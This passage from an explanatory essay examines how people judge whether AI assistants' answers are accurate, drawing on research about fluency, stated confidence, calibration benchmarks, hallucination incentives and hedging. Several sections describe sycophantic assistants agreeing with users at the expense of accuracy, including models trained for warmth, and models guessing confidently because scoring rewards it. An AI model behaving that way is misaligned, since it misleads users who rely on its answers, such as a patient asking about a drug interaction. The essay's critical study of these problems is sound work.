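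More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Promotional language also followed this pattern.

These results are weaker evidence about fluency than they first appear. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity by the length of words and sentences, so a high score means that a text is harder to read. They tested an impressive style, and ease of reading may relate to quality differently. Publication is also a rough proxy for quality, especially for the newest papers, which had only months to get published. The detector misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, and researchers with weaker results may use AI more. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause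 and effect. Still, whatever the reason for the reversal, an editor who kept treating elaborate prose as a sign of quality would have been misled by the AI-assisted papers.

### When AI makes writing more informative

AI does not have to weaken the signal. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a person who writes a pitch to an employer or investor:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

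The reader sees only the total and estimates expertise from it. If ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch, the reader's average squared error is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise. If ρ fell from 0.6 to 0.5, for instance, the error would rise from 64% to 75% of that variance.

AI's effect on ρ depends on whose pitches it improves most. If the improvement varies from person to person regardless of expertise, it adds noise. If AI helps novices somewhat more than experts, the two groups' pitches become harder to tell apart. If it helps experts much more, the gap widens and readers judge better than before. If it helps novices so much more that their pitches overtake the experts', readers who know this can treat polish as a sign of a novice. The reversal in the manuscripts resembles this last case, although the data cannot show that it arose this way.

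Cowgill and colleagues also ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators estimated their expertise. On average, access to ChatGPT made the evaluators' errors 4 to 9% larger. But for writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more than non-experts, and the evaluators became more accurate. Perhaps weak English had made it hard to see what some of these writers knew.

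The losses are modest because a candidate's knowledge still goes into the pitch. An assistant's reply has no such person contributing knowledge to it, so its polish is probably weaker evidence of accuracy than these experiments suggest.

### Why easy reading feels true

Readers may keep trusting good prose after it has stopped being evidence of accuracy. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for the ease a person feels while taking in a statement. This feeling is distinct from the fluency of the text itself, which is one of its causes.

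In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in easy-to-read blue or red, and others were in paler or less visible colours. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, although colour is no evidence of where a city is. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and may not be reliable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two later online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more.

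Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose whether they were true or false, a result now called the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for apparent inflation from small studies, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Other researchers think repetition also strengthens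 the links between ideas in memory.

Wording can have a similar effect. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Changing the wording is closer to how an AI assistant's prose might vary than changing the colour of the type, but experiments that reword actual AI answers are a better test.

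Reber and Unkelbach also argue that relying on ease can be reasonable. A statement often feels easy because the reader has come across it before. If most of the statements a person comes across are true, familiar ones are more likely to be true than false. *Judging Truth*, a review of this research, likewise treats ease as a cue that generally improves accuracy. But Reber and Unkelbach require only that the cue do better than chance. An assistant that is right 70% of the time would meet that standard, yet rereading one of its answers makes the answer feel easier without making it more likely to be true.

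People can learn to use ease of reading differently as a cue to truth. In one study that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants first saw a series in which every easy-to-read statement was false. Afterwards they tended to believe statements that were harder to read. In *When Fluency Signals Truth*, Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) tested whether people also learn how much to rely on ease. In the first of their five experiments, 88 students judged 56 obscure statements. Half of the students got feedback implying that easy-to-read statements were true and hard-to-read ones false. The other half got feedback unrelated to readability. Across the experiments, participants relied more on ease when it had led them to answers that were marked correct.

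A user has little chance to learn this way from an assistant, because many of its errors go unnoticed, as the previous section showed. Even a user who noticed every error would need clumsy answers for comparison, and an assistant that gives one clumsy answer in 60 provides few of them. The user is more likely to rely on a habit formed by reading human writing.

### Why confident speakers persuade

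A confident manner can work in a similar way. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Psychologists call this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

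Confidence can also distort people's impression of the track record. Stone explains in *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001) that people think a more confident adviser has been right more often, even when this is false. A user who keeps only a rough mental tally could therefore be swayed by confidence twice, first when judging the answer and again when recalling how often past answers were right.

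Not everyone has this preference. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself suggested high certainty. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is reasonable, since an adviser who always sounds equally sure gives no sign of which predictions are more likely to be right, but variation helps only if the confident predictions are right more often.

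Confident advisers can lose their advantage when people discover their mistakes. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues gave people testimony containing an error. The error did more damage to a witness who had been confident about it than to one who had been unsure, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun found something similar for advisers in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). When people could see how accurate the advice had been, they gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the information for more confident advisers.

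The correction therefore requires people to learn that a particular answer was wrong and to remember how sure the adviser sounded. But a confident answer can make checking seem unnecessary, so people may not learn that it was wrong.

### What a text can still reveal

Good writing may help users tell which systems are more accurate, even where it barely helps them judge one system's next answer, because developers who improve a model's knowledge often improve its prose as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old model is right 60% of the time and writes fluently half the time, while a new one is right 90% of the time and writes fluently 99% of the time. Suppose also that within each model, right and wrong answers are equally fluent. A user who thinks either model equally likely to have written an answer should be 80% confident in a fluent one and 61% confident in a clumsy one.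 Once the user knows which model wrote the answer, its fluency is no further guide to its accuracy. So the quality of the prose could help someone choose between assistants, but only while some of them still write badly.

Clear writing is useful even when it isn't evidence of accuracy, because it makes an answer's exact claims easier to identify and check. In the earlier example, a wrong answer cost $100 and a check cost $10, so checking was worthwhile when the chance of error was above 10%. If clearer prose cuts the cost of a check to $5, checking is worthwhile above 5%.

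Some details of an answer can be checked against an outside source, and the result is better evidence than the answer's style. A model can invent a page number as fluently as it can recall one, so a precise reference is weak evidence until the user looks it up. Suppose the source exists and supports the claim for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A successful check then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise confidence from 70% to 87.5%. The detail also has to matter to the decision. Both grapefruit replies named the enzyme involved, so confirming the enzyme would not have helped the patient, who needed to check the claim that juice in the morning is harmless.

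A contradiction is more conclusive, because two incompatible statements cannot both be true. A user's confidence levels in the two should therefore add up to no more than 100%. If the patient was 70% sure of the first grapefruit reply and would have been 70% sure of the second, they have to lower at least one of those figures. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence, because a short wrong answer can easily be consistent with itself.

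Asking the same question in a new conversation can reveal contradictions that a single reply would not. Suppose the assistant repeats its answer 90% of the time when it is right and 45% when it is wrong. A repeated answer then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises confidence from 70% to 82%, as much as the human adviser's fluency did. A different answer lowers confidence in the first one to 30%. The check works to the extent that a model's wrong answers vary between conversations.

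However, some errors are stable, and asking again cannot reveal them. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and always recur, and 12 of the 30 wrong ones are fixed misconceptions that also recur every time. Even after a thousand identical replies, the user should be no more than 85% confident (70 ÷ 82) without consulting a different source. The illusory truth effect may still make the claim feel more certain with each reading.

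### Agreement from a sycophantic assistant

Repeated questioning also fails if the user's own opinion influences the replies. This can happen through sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Training an assistant to be warm may strengthen this tendency. Suppose a user is 60% sure of a belief and asks an assistant to confirm it. The shares in the first two columns are invented.

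| | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement | User's confidence after agreement | User's confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assistant | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 87% | 16% |
| Sycophantic assistant | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 65% | 13% |

Agreement from the sycophantic assistant is weak evidence because the assistant would probably have agreed anyway. Like fluency in the first table, agreement appears almost as often with wrong answers as with right ones. The sycophantic assistant rarely disagrees, but its disagreement is slightly more informative than the independent assistant's because it occurs despite the tendency to agree.

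A user who does not know about the sycophancy would treat the agreement as independent support and become 87% confident when their confidence should be 65%. The mistake is hard to notice because an answer that repeats what the user already thinks is familiar and easy to process. Arguing with the assistant does not solve the problem. It may abandon an answer simply in response to pressure, so the change is poor evidence that the original answer was wrong.

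Users can get better evidence by asking the question before they reveal what they think. They can also test for sycophancy by suggesting opposite answers in two separate conversations. If the assistant tells the patient that grapefruit juice is safe when the patient seems to think so, and dangerous when the patient seems worried, neither reply should change the patient's mind.

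## Tests of the models: stated confidence, published scores and accuracy

The patient with two conflicting replies about grapefruit could also ask the assistant how sure it is of each. If it says 95% for one and 60% for the other, the patient has a cue that varies from answer to answer, unlike an overall record. The assistant's maker probably also publishes test scores, which could stand in for the tally the patient never kept. But both come from the party whose reliability is in doubt, so researchers check them against questions with known answers.

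### How researchers score stated confidence

Researchers test stated confidence by sorting many answers into bins by confidence, then comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. They need many answers because a single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether a stated confidence of 80% was the right level.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
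|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points too confident |
| 70% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 10 points too doubtful |

The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Here it is 10 points. A simpler measure, overconfidence, is average confidence minus overall accuracy. This assistant's average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 83%, so its overconfidence is 2 points, because its underconfident answers offset most of the overconfident ones.

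Neither measure captures discrimination. Ana, who gave 80% to ten answers of which eight were right, has a calibration error of zero. Ben, who gave the right ones 60% and the wrong ones 40%, has an error of 40 points despite his perfect discrimination. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better:

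Ana: 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

Ben: 0.8 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16

They tie for opposite reasons, and correcting for how each of them uses the scale would improve only Ben's score, to 0. Users therefore can't tell from a published Brier score alone whether they could correct an assistant's figures or should ignore them.

### Stated confidence in eleven models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 by asking them for answers and for the probability that each answer was right. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied widely by model and task. The table gives average stated confidence, then accuracy, for four of the models on true-or-false trivia, LSAT logic puzzles and reading questions from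 the SAT, the American college admission test.

| Model | Trivia | LSAT logic | SAT reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93%, 85% right | 86%, 36% right | 79%, 93% right |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92%, 84% right | 71%, 45% right | 83%, 99% right |
| GPT-o3 | 83%, 86% right | 82%, 97% right | 76%, 98% right |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99%, 85% right | 98%, 97% right | 93%, 99% right |

GPT-4o stated more confidence in its logic answers, most of which were wrong, than in its reading answers, nearly all of which were right. A user who relied on those figures to decide what to check would have checked the reading answers first. On the same logic puzzles, GPT-o3 stated slightly less confidence than GPT-4o and was right almost every time. A stated confidence of about 85% is therefore hard to interpret until someone has compared that model's confidence with its accuracy on that kind of question.

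Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy is 95% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, while its confidence falls only from 85% to 75%. The model is then underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones, without any change in how it reports confidence.

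The team built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone, because trivia and logic puzzles also differ in other ways. Each question gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the chance that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real chance. The models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the real chance was 92.0%.

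Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their calibration error on LifeEval averaged 3.7 points, compared with 15 for the other six. Some may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never showed such signs, and their errors of 4.0 and 6.3 points were still smaller than any non-reasoning model's.

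Not all reasoning models could spot errors. In another part of the study, the researchers showed each model ready-made answers, 52% of them true, told it that the answers were its own, and asked how likely each was to be right. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%. Even if it gave every true answer 100%, its confidence in the false ones must have averaged about 91%. GPT-o3's confidence averaged 54%, close to the actual share of true answers, but a model could get the same average by giving every answer 54%, without detecting any errors.

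The exact percentages will not apply to current assistants, and users rarely see confidence stated as a number. The researchers required a number and discarded 54 responses that hedged with phrases such as "maybe". Experiments on wording address how people read such hedges. The numbers were also coarse. On LifeEval, 91% of the figures from the non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, so a user should not read much into the difference between 85% and 90%.

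### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of a model's development. Three of the four worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, the share a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They reason that if many facts appear only once, many more never appear at all, and a model that has matched the statistics of its text will fill the gaps with plausible dates. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told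 it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A finished assistant could avoid such errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach models to do this because developers work towards tests that discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none. A model that always guesses therefore gets a higher score than one with the same knowledge that sometimes declines. The researchers examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

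They propose putting a confidence target, t, into the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is c, the expected score from answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the target, t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points if it answers, so it should decline. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, so the same model should answer.

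The argument shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of their guessing it causes. Michael and colleagues point to another possible cause, that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice options were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards preferred answers. They write that calibration can suffer after that stage. Either cause could produce this loss of calibration. Giving an assistant web search reduces its errors but doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing.

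### How often current models guess

Some testers have started to penalise wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its AA-Omniscience test with much the same complaint about scoring that rewards every attempt. The current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools such as web search. The questions cover fields including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

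hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this rate is the share to which it gave a wrong answer, so "guessing rate" describes it better. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

That was the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it replies. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. The setting can matter as much as the model, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate falls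 to 4% at medium effort.

Three invented assistants show why the rate is easy to misread. Each gets 100 questions and gives no partial answers.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Declined | 8 | 54 | 24 |
| Guessing rate | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 13% | 13% | 47% |

A's guessing rate is six times B's and A answers twice as many questions, but an answer from either is equally likely to be wrong. A and C have the same guessing rate, but C's answers are wrong more than three times as often. A user deciding whether to act on an answer needs the bottom row, which depends on both accuracy and the guessing rate.

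The same arithmetic applies to model updates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, so its successor guesses more readily. But if accuracy had also risen from 60% to 70%, to take invented figures, the share of all questions answered wrongly would have fallen from 20% to about 18%. A low rate isn't evidence of wide knowledge either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test.

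Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads with a net score of 67. It got 79% of the questions right, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort got 58% right, and its guessing rate implies that it answered just under 5% wrongly.

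Which of these two is the better adviser depends on how much harm an error does. The net score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. By that measure, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. With a penalty of 9 points, which corresponds to a target of 90%, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 16. Gemini 4 Carbon moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer is roughly three times the gain from a right one. This recalculation may be unfair to Fable 5.2, which might decline more often if its instructions set a heavier penalty. Still, the grapefruit patient loses little if an assistant declines to answer and refers them to a pharmacist, but could lose a lot by acting on a wrong answer.

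### Benchmark scores as a track record

A published score has some advantages over a personal tally. The testers know the right answers, so they catch every error, and with thousands of questions, luck has little effect on the result. The main weakness of a published score is that someone else chose the questions.

The choice of tests can decide which model ranks first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as the most intelligent in the world. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 61 on the firm's general index, level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1. The research group Epoch AI combines a different set of tests in its index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra came first on that index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software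 engineering alone. OpenAI's claim is true on one reasonable mix of tests and false on another. Neither overall score would help someone choose a model for a question about tax.

Scores also lose value as models improve and as test questions spread. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported fault in a real software project and checks whether the model's repair passes automatic tests. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a reader can't tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

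Testing firms respond by replacing and hiding questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index because models' scores had come too close to the maximum to separate them. It also gave more weight to unpublished questions, to make the index harder to game. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October. However, publishing questions does not always spoil a test. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience differed by only 0.2 points on average.

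A test that replaces its saturated questions is better for comparing models than for predicting whether a model's next answer will be correct. When Artificial Analysis removed the saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed, because the remaining questions were harder. Gemini 4 Carbon's 58% is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on everyday questions, which are probably easier and for which an assistant may be able to search the web.

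### Forecasts as a track record

Forecasting contests avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their predictions. The contests also test stated confidence directly, since a forecast is usually a probability that can be checked against the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May.

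Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Because scores vary so much from question to question, the result is consistent with equal skill but also with a modest advantage for either team.

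This is strong evidence of progress that memorised answers cannot explain, but weaker evidence about any particular assistant. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the near tie applies only to a selected group of programs built for forecasting. Results from dated questions also arrive late. Wilson published the summer results on 1 December, two weeks after Artificial Analysis reported on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model too new to have taken part.

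Even a contest with dated answers needs a sensible baseline. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on another contest, ForecastBench, whose human entrants include superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters received the current market price along with the question. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and none had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested.

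The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two entries that came closest to beating the price. Similar scores for people and models on these questions may therefore mean only that both made similar use of a good estimate that someone else had supplied. Similarly, when an assistant answers using a reliable web page, its accuracy comes partly from the page and may fall when the search finds a worse one.

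### Training for warmth

A published score applies to the version of a model that the testers used, and developers can change a model's manner afterwards. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a friendlier manner affects accuracy. They prepared instructions for rewriting an assistant's replies to express empathy, validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and use an informal "we". The rewritten replies had to keep every factual detail unchanged and add little length. Training for warmth made the models more prone to error and more sycophantic.

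The rewriter was told to keep the facts unchanged. If it did, the warm replies taught the models no new falsehoods, and the damage came from the warm manner itself. Plausibly, a model trained to validate feelings also learns to validate beliefs. A worried patient who writes that the juice must surely be safe in the morning is expressing both a feeling and a belief, and it is hard to comfort the patient while contradicting them.

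An ordinary benchmark could miss most of this damage, because its questions seldom include a user's feelings or opinions. As an invented example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, whatever the user believes. After warmth training, it is right on 88% of neutral questions but only 60% of those in which the user states a mistaken belief. If a quarter of real questions include such a belief, overall accuracy falls to 81%, while the score on a benchmark of neutral questions falls by only 2 points. A score on neutral questions may therefore not hold for a worried user of a warmer version.

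A user choosing between two versions of the same model can therefore count warmth against an answer. Warmth, like fluency, is much less useful for judging a single reply from an assistant that is always warm. Artificial Analysis tests manner separately from accuracy, with a benchmark that rates 30 personality traits. Together, the two sets of results show how friendly an assistant is and how often it answers neutral questions correctly, but not how often it would correct a mistaken user who hoped for agreement.

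## Experiments that change how an answer is worded

A friendly voice or a longer explanation would not make the false grapefruit reply true, so people who believe it more readily in that form are treating its presentation as evidence. Researchers can measure this by showing people the same answer in different forms and asking how likely it is to be right. The comparison is fair only if the answer's accuracy stays the same, because an answer that gains or loses facts may deserve more or less belief.

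### Default explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which were current between 2022 and 2024.

The researchers measured the models' confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the models how sure they were. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D, and scaled them to add up to 100%. If C had the highest probability, at 46%, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants read the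 explanation, without seeing the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

In the first experiment, 122 people each rated 40 answers, with explanations in the models' default style. The researchers computed the calibration error of people's ratings and of the models' probabilities. They also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the earlier example, Ben would score 1, and Ana would score 0.5 if ties count as half. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between people and the model on these two measures.

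| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error, in points** | | | |
| Model's own probabilities | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
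| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities separated the two much better, so they contained information about doubtful answers that readers could not get from the explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging answers about it.

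The calibration gap is harder to interpret, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The small GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 questions chosen for the experiment. A participant who knew the 85% figure and gave it for every answer would have had a calibration error of 22 points, worse than the actual participants' 16.5. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from the choice of questions. The discrimination gap does not have this problem, since raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change their order.

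### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the answers stayed the same but the models wrote nine versions of each explanation. These combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. Each question appeared about equally often in each version, so accuracy was the same for all nine.

The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. The longer the version, the more confident people were in it. But their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, so the extra text made them surer without helping them spot errors. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read superficially and used length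 as a cue.

The level of certainty also had a strong effect, in the expected direction. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the existing ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. In the ratings they kept, the discrimination gap was about one to two thirds smaller than with default explanations. The calibration gap fell from 16 points to 5 for GPT-3.5 and from 14 to 7 for PaLM2. For GPT-4o, people's calibration error fell below the model's own.

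These figures are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same ratings. Across all the cut-offs they tried, people's calibration error for GPT-3.5 averaged about 20 points and their discrimination averaged 0.65, both still better than with default explanations.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its argument. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers asked it to explain briefly why it was unsure, it gave a muddled reason and then named a different option as correct. A reader could reasonably lose confidence because of that explanation, whatever its tone. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models instead reworded their original explanations to sound more or less sure, and matching the wording improved people's judgments by similar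 amounts.

Matching the wording improved participants' judgments of the model but not the accuracy of their own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Accuracy did not rise because recognising a doubtful answer is not enough to find the correct one. Unlike the grapefruit patient, who could call a pharmacist, these participants had only their own knowledge to use.

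### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Unlike matched wording, the hedges tested in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave users no information about which answers were doubtful. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, though the researchers had collected them from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were right.

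One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For the second group, some answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, some began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. People in all four groups could search the web. Apart from the hedges, the first three groups saw the same answers, so the AI's accuracy was the same for each. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was equally likely on right and wrong answers, which gave it a likelihood ratio of 1.

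People still responded to the hedges. Those in the first-person group agreed with the AI 75% of the time and got 73% of the questions right, compared with 81% and 64% for those who saw no hedges. The impersonal group fell in between, with 78% agreement and 68% accuracy, and did not differ significantly from the group without hedges. People without the AI were the most accurate, at 74%. They reported using their own web searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

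An exploratory analysis separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were right.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
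| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

Hedges reduced overreliance but led people to reject some correct answers, especially in the impersonal group. People in the first-person group also seem to have become more careful about answers without a hedge. When such an answer was wrong, 44% of them still got the question right, compared with 33% of people whose AI never hedged. These estimates are uncertain because each comes from only four questions.

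Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people in the two hedged groups, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. They were wrong, although that would be a sensible way to interpret a colleague's hedge. A few people thought the system was trying to avoid liability or to seem more human.

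First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. People who saw them averaged 2.9 out of 5 on willingness, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no hedges. The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they judged the system. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant may therefore have a reason to avoid hedges, even when the hedges make users more accurate.

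### Conversational style and false health advice

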